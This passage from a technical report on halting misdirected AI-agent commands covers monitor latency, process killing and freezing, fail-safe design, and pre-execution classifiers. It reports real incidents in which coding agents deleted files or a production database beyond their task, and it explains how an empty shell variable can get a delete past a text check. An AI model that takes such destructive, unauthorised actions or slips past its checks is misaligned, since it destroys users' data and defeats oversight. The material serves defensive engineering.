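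The July record doesn't give a time for each error. The earliest timed sign of trouble is in Cursor's log, about 12 seconds after the command started, though the first error may have come much sooner. If it came at 12 seconds, and files were lost at the average rate, about 62,000 would have gone with a monitor that needed another 0.1 seconds to stop the command, and about 88,000 with one that needed another five seconds. Even with the slower monitor, most of the delay would have come before the first error appeared.

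Buffering matters less. Although `rm -v` can delete about 178 files before its first line gets through a pipe, deleting that many takes 0.03 seconds at the July rate and 0.4 seconds at the September rate.

A rule that requires several error lines halts a command later than a rule that requires one. If the June deletion printed its roughly one thousand error lines evenly over 20 minutes, one appeared every 1.2 seconds, and a rule that requires four lines would have halted it 3.6 seconds later than a rule that requires one. In practice, refusals tend to come in bursts, because a protected folder usually contains many protected files.

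The way the supervisor stops the command can also add to the delay. If it signals the process to exit and waits five seconds before killing it, the process can keep deleting for those five seconds.

### How long different judges take

Several papers from 2026 report how long a judge takes to reach a verdict. The timings come from different hardware and mostly cover checks of prompts or planned tool calls, so only large differences between them are meaningful for an output monitor.

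Text matching is the fastest kind of check. *Autonomous Topology Mutation* (2026) timed a safety check that runs regular expressions inside the agent's process. Over 10,000 calls, the check averaged 0.24 milliseconds, and 99% of calls took no more than 0.4 milliseconds. The pattern rules in *Parallax* (2026), a system that checks an agent's actions before they run, also took less than a millisecond.

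Putting the rules in a separate process adds communication time. The rule checker that Yuan and colleagues tested runs as a separate service, and its median time of 8.3 milliseconds includes the round trip. CNCF, a foundation for open-source cloud software, describes a similar arrangement called Prempti, in which a hook sends each tool call through a local socket to a rule engine and waits for a decision. CNCF gives no timings for Prempti.

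Start-up can take far longer than communication. The small classifier in *Parallax* took a median of 1.9 seconds, mostly to start the software that runs the model, whereas models of its type typically need 10 to 50 milliseconds. A supervisor should therefore load its judge before the command begins and keep it running.

*Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes a small classifier that converts text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, and passes it to a simple statistical model. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a judge that produces a single token, either "allow" or "block", in a median time of 19 to 25 milliseconds, excluding network and application overhead. The judge saves time by reusing stored computation for the unchanged part of the prompt. An output monitor could do the same for the scope and the command, so its model would process only the new lines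 of output.

A large language model takes longer, especially if it writes out its reasoning. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) compared two judges on the same type of graphics processor. One gave only a verdict, in about three tokens, and the other took ten times as long to write a decision and a reason in about 78 tokens. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) found the same ratio, with 0.067 seconds for a verdict alone and 0.664 seconds when the model reasoned first. If the extra text only explains the verdict, the supervisor can request it after stopping the command, but reasoning that improves the verdict has to come before it.

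| Judge | Time | Files deleted meanwhile at 5,150 a second |
|---|---|---|
| Regular expressions in the same process (*Autonomous Topology Mutation*) | 0.24 milliseconds, mean | 1 |
| Rules in a separate service (Yuan and colleagues) | 8.3 milliseconds, median | 43 |
| Embedding and small classifier (*Reflex-Guard*) | 53 milliseconds, mean | 270 |
| Language model, verdict only (*SAFETY SENTRY*) | 0.15 seconds, mean | 770 |
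| Language model with a reason (*SAFETY SENTRY*) | 1.57 seconds, mean | 8,100 |
| Language model over the internet (*Parallax*) | 2.1 seconds, median | 10,800 |

Designs that call a model several times are even slower. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested safety checks for agents that control robots. A check in which several models debate added 9.7 seconds per task.

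The slowest calls matter too, because a single runaway delete may coincide with one of them. The slowest 1% of calls took at least 0.33 seconds in *Reflex-Guard* and at least 4.8 seconds for the language model in *Parallax*.

The average delay can also be much shorter than the delay on a dangerous command. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a system that sends 3.1% of its decisions to a language model and settles the rest with faster checks, so its average delay is only 0.073 seconds per run. But a decision that reaches the language model takes 1.2 seconds, and an unusual deletion could easily be one of those.

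An output monitor that works from a copy of the output doesn't delay harmless commands, however slow its judge is. This is an advantage over checks before execution, which make the agent wait every time. For example, the safety model in *StepGuard* (2026) takes 0.6 seconds per call and accounts for about 7% of the total time on a set of test tasks.

### When a slow judge is fast enough

If a command deletes files at a steady rate, the share lost before the stop is the detection delay divided by the time the command would have taken to finish. If evidence had appeared immediately, a five-second delay would have let the July command delete 12% of the files and the September command 5%.

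Longer runs leave more time to stop them. In Saw_Moe's post *Claude deleted my one week work!* on Google's developer forum, the agent reports that a recursive delete had been running for more than 16 minutes and had removed a web application's source code. Five seconds is about 0.5% of that time. However, the command may have deleted the source code in the first few seconds and less important files after that.

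A slow judge will almost never stop the deletion of a small folder in time. At the July rate, a command would delete 2,000 source files in 0.4 seconds. *Potential destructive command mis-parsing on Windows* reports that a timeout ended a misdirected Codex delete after about 14 seconds, but by then the command appeared to have deleted everything in the workspace.

Some kinds of damage take longer than deletion. Copying 10 GB of private files to an outside server at 10 MB a second takes about 17 minutes, so a judge that needed two seconds could stop the transfer after 20 MB. That would protect most of a photo collection, but a password file could easily fit within those 20 MB.

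For fast deletions, the supervisor can freeze the command first and judge it afterwards. Suppose a text matcher freezes the command within 10 milliseconds of the first suspicious line, and a language model then takes 2.1 seconds to decide. The command deletes about 50 files after that line, compared with about 10,800 if it kept running while the model decided.

A mistaken freeze delays the user only briefly. If the matcher froze one command in 20 for a user who runs 500 a day, the 25 pauses would add up to less than a minute a day, whereas a rule that killed commands at that rate would be unusable.

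A frozen command can wait for a person to review it. Yuan and colleagues describe a system that checks for a reviewer's answer every two seconds and stops waiting after five minutes. A frozen delete command removes no files during that wait, whereas a five-minute delay would be too long if the command were still running. The main drawback is that some programs fail after a long pause, for example because a network connection has closed.

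### Damage from a single request

Some actions do all their damage at once. On 24 April 2026, a Cursor agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Farrant (2026) reported on the incident for Euronews in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*. PocketOS's founder and Railway, which hosted the database, also published accounts.

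In the founder's account (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*), the agent was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for testing. It ran into a problem with login credentials and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, the storage unit that holds a database. In an unrelated file, it found an access token that Crane had created for managing web domains. The token also allowed deletions, so the agent used it to send Railway a single `volumeDelete` request with the volume's ID.

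Railway's own account confirms that it carried out the deletion immediately and offered no way to undo it (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). Crane says the deletion took nine seconds but doesn't explain what that time includes.

An output monitor could not have prevented the loss, however fast it was. The agent sent the request with the web client `curl`, which prints a server's response only after the server sends it, and by then the server had accepted the request. Killing `curl` earlier would have stopped the program on the agent's machine, but not a request that had already reached Railway. The loss is complete as soon as the server acts, so the estimate of rate times delay doesn't apply.

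The command text named the deletion and the volume's ID, but the ID doesn't show whether the volume belongs to staging or production. The agent wrote afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A check before the command ran would have had to look up the ID or require approval for every `volumeDelete`.

Dropping a database table and sending a payment are similar, so an output monitor can at best prevent the next such request.

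### How snapshots and backups change the cost

Crane initially restored PocketOS from a three-month-old backup because newer ones seemed to have disappeared with the volume. According to Abdelwahab, the request had only made the newer backups look unavailable, and Railway also keeps off-site copies in case of disaster. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that Railway restored the data, apparently in full. The outage still lasted more than 30 hours, and PocketOS's customers spent a Saturday without their booking records.

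Railway then began keeping volumes deleted by a program's request for 48 hours, as it already did for volumes deleted in its dashboard (*Changelog #0288*, 2026). At least one other customer had lost a volume before the change. In *Postgress volume lost*, a user asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, and a Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent. Abdelwahab describes the principle behind the delay as "make the destructive thing slow". With the 48-hour window, someone can notice the mistake a day later and still recover the volume.

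Ordinary backups don't delay the deletion, but they reduce how much of it is permanent:

files lost for good ≈ files deleted per second × detection delay × share of files changed since the last backup

Suppose 1% of the files have changed since last night's backup. At the July rate, a five-second delay would permanently destroy about 257 files, compared with 25,700 without a backup, and the user would need time to restore the rest. Cutting the delay to 0.1 seconds would save about 250 files instead of about 25,200. A user with good backups can therefore accept a slower halting rule that raises fewer false alarms. A harness could reduce the permanent loss further by taking a snapshot (a record of the file system at one moment) just before each recursive delete.

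The copies have to be out of the command's reach. In the September case, the developer had a history of the project in Git, a version control system, but it was on the same machine and the agent deleted its contents too. InternetUA reports that Git's index survived, so Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had the files. The developer had no remote backup, and other users criticised him for this, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*.

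Backups also expire. Railway keeps daily backups for six days, weekly ones for 27 days and monthly ones for 89 days. If nobody notices a deletion for a week, the daily copies that contained the files are gone, and the best remaining copy may be several days older. The Cursor agents reported a success in June and a failed cleanup in July, so a user who had lost less might not have looked further. A halt that comes too late to save any files can still alert the user while recent backups exist.

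## Stopping the command and the agent

When the halting rule fires, the supervisor has to stop every process the command started and then keep the agent from starting more. The harness usually starts a shell, which starts the program that does the damage. If the supervisor stops only the shell, that program can keep running.

### Signals and process groups on Linux

A Linux program receives a request to stop as a signal, a short numbered message from the operating system. A program can catch the SIGTERM signal, remove its temporary files and exit, but it can also ignore it. No program can catch or ignore SIGKILL, which makes the kernel end the process. Even then, a process waiting for a disk or a network drive may not end until the wait is over.

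Supervisors often send SIGTERM, wait a few seconds and then send SIGKILL. `rm` doesn't catch SIGTERM, so either signal ends it at once. But a script might catch SIGTERM, so a supervisor that detects a runaway delete should send SIGKILL immediately.

Suppose the agent's command is `rm -rf "$SCRATCH/usr/bin"; echo done`. The shell runs as process 4321 and starts `rm` as process 4322. Sending SIGKILL to 4321 ends the shell, but `rm` keeps running as an orphan. The supervisor can kill both by signaling their process group with `kill -KILL -- -4321`, where the minus sign before 4321 marks it as a group number. The wrapper must first put the shell in its own group. Otherwise the shell joins the harness's group, and signaling that group would kill the harness too.

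A child process can leave the group. The `setsid` utility starts a program in a new group, and many server programs detach themselves the same way. The supervisor could look for detached children by following each process's record of its parent, but Linux assigns a new parent when the original one exits, so the record no longer leads back to the command. A program can also start another child between the search and the signal.

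Permissions can also prevent a supervisor from stopping a command. An ordinary account can't signal a process that runs as administrator, so a supervisor running under the user's account can't kill `sudo rm`, the deletion command that is most important to stop.

### Control groups

Linux uses control groups mainly to limit how much memory and processor time a set of programs can take, but they also solve the problem of detached child processes. A new process joins its parent's control group, and calling `setsid` doesn't move it out.

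Each control group appears as a directory of small files. Writing `1` to `cgroup.kill` kills every process in the group, including any that are just starting. This file requires Linux 5.14 (2021) or later. Writing `1` to `cgroup.freeze` pauses all the processes, and writing `0` lets them continue. The wrapper should enter the new group before it starts the command, so that no child process can start outside the group.

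Killing the command's control group is the best method on Linux, but it covers only the command's own descendants. If the command schedules a job with `at`, a system service starts that job in a different control group. A process with enough rights can also move itself to another group.

### Job objects on Windows

Windows has no direct equivalent of these signals. Its basic call, `TerminateProcess`, ends one process without warning, and its child processes keep running. In the Cursor deletions, the agent's shell started `cmd`, which did the deleting itself because `rmdir` is part of `cmd`. Ending only the agent's shell would not have stopped the deletions.

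The Windows command `taskkill /T /F` ends a process and its children. It finds them by their parent's process ID, so it can miss a grandchild whose parent has already exited. A job object, the Windows counterpart to a control group, is more reliable. Children join the job automatically unless it allows them to break away, and one call ends every process in it. The wrapper can create the command suspended, add it to the job and then let it run.

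Freezing is harder on Windows, which has no documented call that freezes a whole job. The supervisor has to suspend every thread (a separate line of execution within a process) one at a time, while threads that are still running can start new ones. Programs that the command launches through the task scheduler or Windows' management service don't join the job.

### Containers, Linux on Windows and other machines

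With Docker, the program the agent runs is only a client. `docker exec`, for example, has a background service start a process inside a container, and killing the client can leave that process running, so the supervisor has to send its stop request to the service. `docker kill` ends the container immediately and `docker pause` freezes it, though both affect everything else running there. `docker stop` is a poor choice for a runaway delete because by default it sends SIGTERM and waits up to ten seconds before sending SIGKILL. Linux ignores SIGTERM for a container's main process unless the program has set up a handler, so a simple script often keeps running for the full ten seconds.

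Windows Subsystem for Linux has a similar boundary. Its current version runs Linux in a virtual machine, so a Windows job object can contain the `wsl.exe` client but not the Linux `rm` started through it. From Windows, `wsl --terminate` stops one Linux installation and `wsl --shutdown` stops them all, along with any harmless work in them. A Linux command can also start a Windows program, which runs outside the Linux control group. A supervisor should therefore run on the same side as the command, and a system that lets either side start programs on the other needs a supervisor on each.

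A command running on another machine needs a supervisor on that machine. If the agent runs a delete through `ssh` without a terminal, killing the local client closes the connection, but the remote `rm` may keep running until it next tries to print something, so a delete that prints nothing could run to the end.

Databases behave similarly. By default, a PostgreSQL server running a long `DELETE` detects that its client has disconnected only when it next tries to communicate with the client. By then, it may have finished and committed the deletion. The supervisor would have to open a second connection to cancel the statement.

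### Killing or freezing

A frozen command keeps its memory, open files and place in the work, so it can continue after a false alarm. It also keeps its locks, so if a database migration (a change to a database's structure or contents) has locked a table, freezing the migration can leave every other user of that table waiting. Network connections may time out, and the harness may reach its own time limit and report a failure. The supervisor should pause the harness's timer or extend the limit.

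Killing releases the locks but can leave the work half done. The damage depends on the type of command:

| Command | If the supervisor kills it halfway | Better first response |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive delete | The remaining files survive, and the user can run it again if it was legitimate | Kill |
| Migration in a single transaction | The database undoes the changes | Kill |
| Series of table changes in MySQL | Earlier changes are permanent and later ones are missing | Freeze |
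| Package installation on Debian | Some packages may be only partly configured | Freeze |
| Firmware update | The device may not start again | Let it finish, if possible |
| Unknown script | Unpredictable | Freeze |

The choice of signal can matter too. Git, for example, creates a lock file while it changes its index. On SIGTERM it removes the file and exits, but after SIGKILL the file remains, and later Git commands fail until someone deletes it. If the supervisor has frozen Git, it must resume it before Git can handle SIGTERM and clean up. That risk is reasonable with Git but not with a delete command, which could delete more before it exits.

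A supervisor could combine the two methods like this:

```
halt(command, evidence):
    freeze the command's control group or job
    refuse all new tool calls from this agent and its subagents
    save the evidence
    if the command is a recursive delete:
        kill the group
    otherwise:
        wait for a person to resume it or kill it
    report the halt to the user
```

The supervisor freezes the delete command first so that no more files are lost during the other steps. SIGKILL works on a frozen process, so the supervisor can then kill the command without resuming it.

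### Stopping the agent as well

If the supervisor kills only the command, the harness returns an ordinary failure to the model. On Linux, a command ended by SIGKILL usually has exit code 137. The kernel also uses SIGKILL when a machine runs out of memory, so a model could easily conclude from the code that the job was too large and run the same delete in smaller batches. The harness should report that a supervisor stopped the command and name the path that triggered the halt.

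A clear message is still not enough. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, measured how reliably agents follow a record of which steps they may take. The agents worked through procurement plans in which users cancelled some steps and asked again about finished ones. With a 235-billion-parameter model that didn't reason before each turn, the share of episodes without an error depended on how the rules reached the agent:

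| What the agent got | Episodes without an error |
|---|---|
| The conversation only | 38% |
| An accurate checklist | 55% |
| An instruction at each turn | 84% |
| An instruction, and a gate that refused forbidden actions | 98% |

In one episode, the model wrote that the checklist marked a step as done, then repeated the step. When the same model reasoned before each turn, the results with instructions and with the gate no longer differed significantly. These tasks were bookings, not shell commands, but the lesson probably applies to halts: the harness should refuse the next call instead of asking the model not to make it.

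The same experiments show that a mistaken gate can make an agent perform worse. On a benchmark where the agent had to judge from ordinary text whether an action was due, a smaller model did worse when that judgement was enforced than when it had only the conversation. Users therefore need an easy way to lift a halt that blocks the agent.

The block must also cover commands still running in the background and any subagents, which are agents the main one starts to do part of the work. A harness's own interrupt may not be enough. According to *Interrupt Hooks and Task @ Mentions in Codex CLI v0.150.0* (2026), the Codex hook that runs when someone interrupts a turn never runs for subagents. It has at most three seconds to finish, and it receives neither the reason for the interruption nor the tool's partial output.

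### The record and the right to resume

The supervisor has to keep its own record, because the harness may save neither the reason for the halt nor the output that led to it. A useful record would contain:

- the command exactly as the model wrote it, with its working directory, scope and declared target
- the lines that triggered the halt, with the time of each, and the rule they met
- the times at which the supervisor sent the stop and the last process ended or froze
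- any processes it could not stop
- who resumed or killed the command, and when

The times would let the user estimate how much was lost and help developers measure detection delay. The list of surviving processes matters most during the incident, since someone may need to stop those processes by hand.

The record should be kept where the command can't delete it, such as under another account or on another machine. MuleSoft, which sells software for connecting business systems, writes each use of its agent kill switch to a hash-chained record. Each entry contains a short code calculated from the previous entry, so altering an old entry breaks the chain and reveals the change. Hash chaining is probably unnecessary on a personal laptop, but on a company's servers it would help an investigator trust the record, provided that nobody could rewrite the whole chain.

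Only a person should be able to resume a frozen command. On a laptop that can be the user who set the task, but on a production server it should be someone responsible for the data, since the person running the agent may have made the same mistake about the target. Running the supervisor under a separate account keeps the agent's later commands from killing it. But the paused command still belongs to the agent's account, so if the supervisor paused it with the signal SIGSTOP, a later command could restart it with SIGCONT. Freezing the command through its control group is safer because SIGCONT doesn't wake it, provided that only the supervisor's account can write to the group's files.

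### Authority that doesn't depend on the model

A supervisor's stop order should take effect without approval from the agent's model or from a classifier that judges the agent's actions. The model is idle while the command runs, and it may share the mistake the supervisor has to correct.

A safety classifier can also block a stop command, because killing a process or shutting down a system can look like sabotage. In the Mythic Society case, a classifier reportedly blocked the agent's attempts to stop a deletion it had started. A classifier may order a halt but should not be able to block one, so the supervisor's stop should bypass the permission system that governs the agent.

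The supervisor needs only the power to freeze or kill the processes under its wrapper and to block that agent's next call. It doesn't need the right to delete files, run other commands or shut down the machine. With those limits, hostile text planted in the output can still trigger the fairly simple text matcher, but it can at worst interrupt the work.

### When the supervisor itself fails

A supervisor fails open if commands continue without it after it crashes, and fails closed if they stop. Neither is always better.

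Suppose the supervisor crashes once in 10,000 commands, and one command in a million runs away. If the two events are independent, they coincide once in 10 billion commands. Under a fail-closed design, a user who runs 500 commands a day would lose one to a supervisor crash every 20 days. The coincidence that the design guards against would happen about once every 55,000 years. On these numbers, failing open looks clearly better.

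But the failures are unlikely to be independent. A runaway delete can remove the supervisor's files, just as the May delete removed parts of Cursor. A flood of error messages can exhaust the supervisor's memory, and an agent that treats the supervisor as an obstacle might kill it. If nobody notices that the supervisor has crashed, every later command will also run unmonitored.

The operating system can provide a fail-closed stop without help from the crashed program. On Windows, a job object can be set to kill all its processes when the last program holding it open exits. On Linux, the wrapper can run the command in a separate process namespace, which containers use to isolate their processes. If the namespace's main process dies, the kernel kills all the others. The supervisor can be that main process, or the main process can set itself to be killed when the supervisor dies.

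Ordinary pipes give weaker protection. If the supervisor crashes and no other program holds the pipe's reading end, a program such as `rm` normally stops the next time it tries to print, but a delete that prints nothing keeps running.

A hung supervisor is harder to detect than a crashed one because its process still exists. A small second program can check for a regular "still working" message from the supervisor and freeze the command if the messages stop. It could then restart the supervisor and let the command continue. Freezing is a good compromise between killing the command and letting it run unmonitored, since most supervisor failures will happen during harmless commands.

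The choice is easier before a command starts. Failing closed is nearly always right then, because refusing to start a command without a working supervisor leaves no half-finished work and makes the failure obvious.

### What a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied monitors that check each step of a program just before the program takes it and can only respond by ending the program. He proved that such a monitor can enforce at most safety properties, which are rules that some bad thing never happens.

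The exact condition is that any run that breaks the rule must do so after a finite number of steps, and no later step can repair it. If Γ is the set of permitted runs, σ is a run and σ[..i] is its first i steps, then

σ ∉ Γ ⇒ there is an i such that σ[..i]τ ∉ Γ for every continuation τ

"This command deletes nothing outside `/home/ana/demo`" is a safety property, because once the command has deleted `/usr/bin/awk`, nothing it does next can make the run acceptable. A monitor that can only end the run can't enforce a rule like "a migration that starts must also finish", even with a better matcher or halting rule. That rule isn't a safety property, because a half-finished migration can still be completed, and the monitor would break the rule by stopping the migration halfway.

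The result gives only an upper limit, because monitors can't enforce some safety properties either. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. A monitor can stop the program but can't stop time from passing, so the wait continues. Schneider also assumes that the program can't alter the monitor or falsify its input. An output monitor that runs under another account meets the first condition but not the second, because the command writes the text that the monitor reads.

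*Edit automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) describes a more powerful monitor, which can end a program, suppress a single action and let the program continue, or insert actions of its own. Such a monitor can enforce some rules that are not safety properties. For example, it could hold back the steps of a migration until it had received all of them, then carry them out together. It could also replace a file deletion with a move to a temporary folder.

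An output monitor can't do any of this to a deletion, because it receives the output line after the deletion has been attempted. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) provides a better model for this case. It separates actions that a monitor can prevent from actions that it can only observe. If an action of the second kind breaks a rule, the monitor can detect the violation but can't stop it. It can still use that action as a reason to prevent others. For example, a monitor that controls logins can enforce "no login for three time units after a failure", even though it can't prevent the failure.

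The supervisor can guarantee that no new tool call begins after it detects a suspicious line, because the harness has to start every call. It can only limit the loss from the command that is already running, which may delete more files before the stop arrives. The exception is when the first suspicious lines report refused deletions. The attempt has already broken the rule, but the supervisor may still stop the command before it deletes anything.

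### Commercial kill switches

Two products of 2026 also stop agents, but a person triggers them and they act mainly on the agent's connection to its model. The security company CrowdStrike launched its AI Kill Switch on 3 November. At launch, it blocked an agent's access to models through a gateway, a server that carries the traffic between them, and termination on the user's machine was due soon but had no date, according to EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026). CrowdStrike (2026) describes the switch as already terminating agents through its security software on each machine and preventing them from running again, but warns that this description may cover unreleased features. The launch report is therefore probably the safer guide to what customers could use that day.

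Subin (2026) reported in *CrowdStrike launches AI kill switch that it says can stop internal agents* that CrowdStrike's system can detect an agent's activity automatically, but that a person has to decide to cut the agent off and later to restore its access.

MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch lets an operator stop one request, one session, one agent or everything belonging to one customer. It blocks the agent's traffic at every model gateway the customer runs through MuleSoft, and other agents on the network refuse its requests. A single Restore command returns the agent to its earlier state. MuleSoft argues that operators will act sooner if a mistaken stop delays work by only seconds, which is also the main argument for freezing a command.

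Cutting off the model prevents the next tool call, but an `rm` that is already running will continue because it doesn't need the model. Restoring the agent doesn't bring back the files either. Slashdot's *Can CrowdStrike's New 'AI Kill Switch' Shut Down Rogue AI Agents?* (2026) quotes a Gartner analyst, Apeksha Kaushik, who calls CrowdStrike's switch an emergency brake, "not a rewind button". A switch at the gateway wouldn't stop a runaway delete on a laptop. CrowdStrike's planned termination on the machine itself could do so once it is available, but only if it also ends the processes that the agent has started.

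## Rules and models that check an agent's actions

Some monitors check a tool call before it executes, and others check the agent's entire run. Both can use the user's request and the agent's earlier actions, which a line of output rarely shows.

### Lists, hooks and classifiers

The simplest check before an action runs is a permission list. Claude Code users can write rules that allow a tool call, deny it or require a prompt. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, deny rules apply even in the mode that skips other prompts.

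A hook can run a program instead of comparing the call with a list. One example in Anthropic's documentation searches `rm` commands for the text `rm -rf` and blocks any that contain it. This rule is easy to understand, but it blocks a routine cleanup of `/tmp/build` as well as a deletion of `/usr`. A similar hook in Cursor would not have stopped the three Windows deletions, which used `rmdir`.

In auto mode, Claude Code applies the user's rules first, then approves reads and most edits inside the working directory. It sends nearly everything else to a classifier, a model that approves or refuses calls in place of the user.

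The classifier reads the user's messages, the project's instruction file and the agent's calls, apart from simple lookups. It doesn't read tool output, and Anthropic accepts that this limits what it can check. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the name in a query result or made it up. But adding tool results and the agent's own messages made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. Anthropic thinks a shorter record is easier to judge. This is a reason to use a separate output monitor instead of one model that reads everything.

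A `PostToolUse` hook could still pass information to the classifier by attaching a note to a finished call, which the classifier reads as coming from the application. The hook might report that the last command reached three folders outside the project, without repeating any of the output. But this hook doesn't run after a failed command, so an `rm` that printed refusals would leave no note.

In most of the missed dangerous actions that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) doesn't authorise overwriting the project's history.

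Results from real use are encouraging. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rates are hard to compare because users chose their own mode, and the two groups may have been doing different work.

BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a secondhand summary, reports a much worse result from a stress test that deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that exceeded the agent's authority, and 70% of those that reached the classifier. Such pairings are probably rarer in ordinary work, but a wrong deletion often involves two similar targets.

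### A command that becomes destructive when the shell expands it

In the earlier example, the agent had a trial installation in `/home/ana/demo/scratch`, and the variable `SCRATCH` was empty because the harness had started a fresh shell. Suppose the agent now wants to empty the whole folder:

| Stage | Command |
|---|---|
| What the agent intends | `rm -rf /home/ana/demo/scratch/*` |
| What the check reads | `rm -rf "$SCRATCH"/*` |
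| After the shell expands the variable | `rm -rf ""/*` |
| After the shell matches filenames | `rm -rf /bin /boot /dev /etc /home` and so on |

The check reads a tidy command with correct quotation marks, and none of the folders that `rm` receives appears in it.

Small differences in the text decide what an empty variable does:

| Command | Effect if `SCRATCH` is empty |
|---|---|
| `rm -rf "$SCRATCH"` | Deletes nothing, because the name is empty |
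| `rm -rf "$SCRATCH/usr/bin"` | Tries to delete `/usr/bin` |
| `rm -rf "$SCRATCH"/*` | Tries to delete every ordinary folder under the root |
| `rm -rf "${SCRATCH:?}"/*` | Stops with an error before `rm` starts |

The `:?` in the last command makes the shell stop if the variable is unset or empty. Anthropic recommends it for deletions of this kind. It adds two characters and needs no monitor, but it doesn't help if the variable contains the wrong path.

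### What Claude Code and Cursor changed in 2026

Anthropic released Claude Code 2.1.205 on 8 July, according to Ishikawa's *Claude Code v2.1.204 to v2.1.205 Major Updates* (2026). In its release notes, Anthropic says auto mode now asks before running `rm -rf` on a variable it can't resolve from context. The current documentation describes this as a block that applies when the variable isn't assigned in the conversation the classifier can see. The block lifts if the user names the exact path, or if the agent runs the command again with the path written out. Writing out the path is a good remedy because it puts the real target in the text the classifier reads.

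The rule could still miss `rm -rf "$SCRATCH/usr/bin"`. An earlier command set `SCRATCH`, so the classifier might use that value and identify the target as the trial folder. To avoid this error, it would have to detect that the value was lost when the new shell started.

Claude Code also has a fixed check for what Anthropic calls critical paths. These include the root directory, the folders directly under it, the user's home directory, and the working directory with its parents. No allow rule can approve an `rm` or `rmdir` command that the check recognises as aimed at one of them. The check also covers a wildcard directly under a variable, as in `rm -rf "$SCRATCH"/*`. The list does not include `/usr/bin`, which is one level below `/usr`.

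The check also examines scripts passed to a second shell. One documented example is nearly the same as the command in the Mythic Society incident, in which the first shell replaced `$1` with nothing. Claude Code now treats that example as a deletion from the root.

In auto mode, Claude Code refuses a command if the terminal prompt for a critical path goes unanswered for two minutes. After three unanswered prompts, it refuses further commands of this kind immediately. This keeps an unattended session from waiting indefinitely.

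Anthropic warns that the check can miss commands and doesn't replace limits set by the operating system. The check covers `rm` and `rmdir`, with separate checks for the Windows deletion commands, but other programs and the harness itself can also delete files. Version 2.1.205 also fixed a Windows bug in which Claude Code, while removing a worktree (an extra working copy of a Git project), followed a link and deleted files outside the worktree. A check on the model's shell commands would not have caught this, because Claude Code's own code deleted the files.

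Cursor offers two protective settings, and both have had gaps. External-File Protection, its workspace boundary, doesn't apply to shell commands. In *Agents deleting files outside workspace without confirmation?*, where the user had a version from March 2026, Cursor's staff also confirmed a bug in which deletions outside the workspace didn't check the setting, although writes did.

The staff suggested File-Deletion Protection instead, which prompts the user before the agent deletes any file. But a user reported in the 2025 post *Delete file protection doesn't protect agent use system commands to delete files* that the agent had removed a folder through PowerShell with delete protection on. The June 2026 incident fits this pattern. A setting that protects files only from certain tools can give users false confidence, because agents readily switch to the shell.

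Auto-review has been Cursor's default mode since version 3.6. Cursor's *llm safety and controls* explains that it runs calls on the user's allowlist, sandboxes other shell commands where it can, and sends the rest to a classifier. According to Cursor's *run modes*, if a command fails in the sandbox with something like a permission error, the agent can rerun it outside the sandbox after the classifier reviews it. The error may mean that the command needed more access or that it had the wrong target. The path in the error could help distinguish the two, so a classifier should have it before approving the rerun. Cursor calls these modes "best-effort guardrails", not a hard security boundary.

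OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a reviewer for Codex, a separate agent that judges only requests to cross the sandbox boundary. If Codex runs a command that deletes the wrong folder inside the workspace, where it can write freely, no request reaches the reviewer.

Willison objects that classifiers give unpredictable results, and prefers a sandbox with fixed limits on files and network connections. Fixed rules are easier to test, but they can be predictably wrong, as when the `rm -rf` hook refuses the same harmless cleanup every time.

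### Rules for single calls and whole plans

Several research systems give developers a more general way to write such rules. In *AgentSpec* (2025), a rule has a trigger (the event that activates it), one or more predicates (true-or-false tests), and a response. For the running example, the trigger could be a shell command about to start, the predicate could be "this command deletes something outside `/home/ana/demo`", and the response could be to stop the command. The response can also have the model plan a corrective action. The predicate is the difficult part, because if it checks only the command's text, the empty variable makes it fail too.

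*Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) replayed recorded runs through AgentSpec with three default rules, covering destructive deletions, web requests that send data out and access to system files. The monitor received the user's request, the current call and the earlier steps, but these rules apply only to the current call. The harmful runs involved problems such as an agent drifting from its role, so the test doesn't show how well AgentSpec catches deletions.

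Yuan and colleagues describe a program that intercepts calls in 14 agent frameworks without changes to the agent's code. It first collects all the text in a call's arguments, including text nested many levels deep. It then searches that text for 22 patterns and applies the operator's own policies. Based on these checks, it allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person.

The program does not read tool output. Its seven pattern categories cover matters such as database attacks, sensitive files and leaked personal data, but none covers ordinary file deletion. An operator who wanted to stop a misdirected delete would probably have to write a policy for it.

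In *NEXUS*, the plan checker from Hossain and colleagues, each step of a plan lists its tool, arguments and permissions, and states whether the action can be undone. The rules assign a severity to each problem, and the statistical model gives the plan a risk score between 0 and 1. The response depends on both:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Two or more critical problems | Block |
| One critical problem, risk score at least 0.75 | Block |
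| One critical problem, lower score | Ask the user |
| A high-severity problem | Ask the user |
| A medium-severity problem | Return the plan for revision |
| No problem, risk score at least 0.70 | Ask the user |
| Anything else | Allow |

The system applies the first row that fits. One rule rates wildcards in file operations as medium severity, so under that rule alone, a plan containing `rm -rf "$SCRATCH"/*` would go back to the agent for revision. This is sensible because the agent could replace the variable with a full path.

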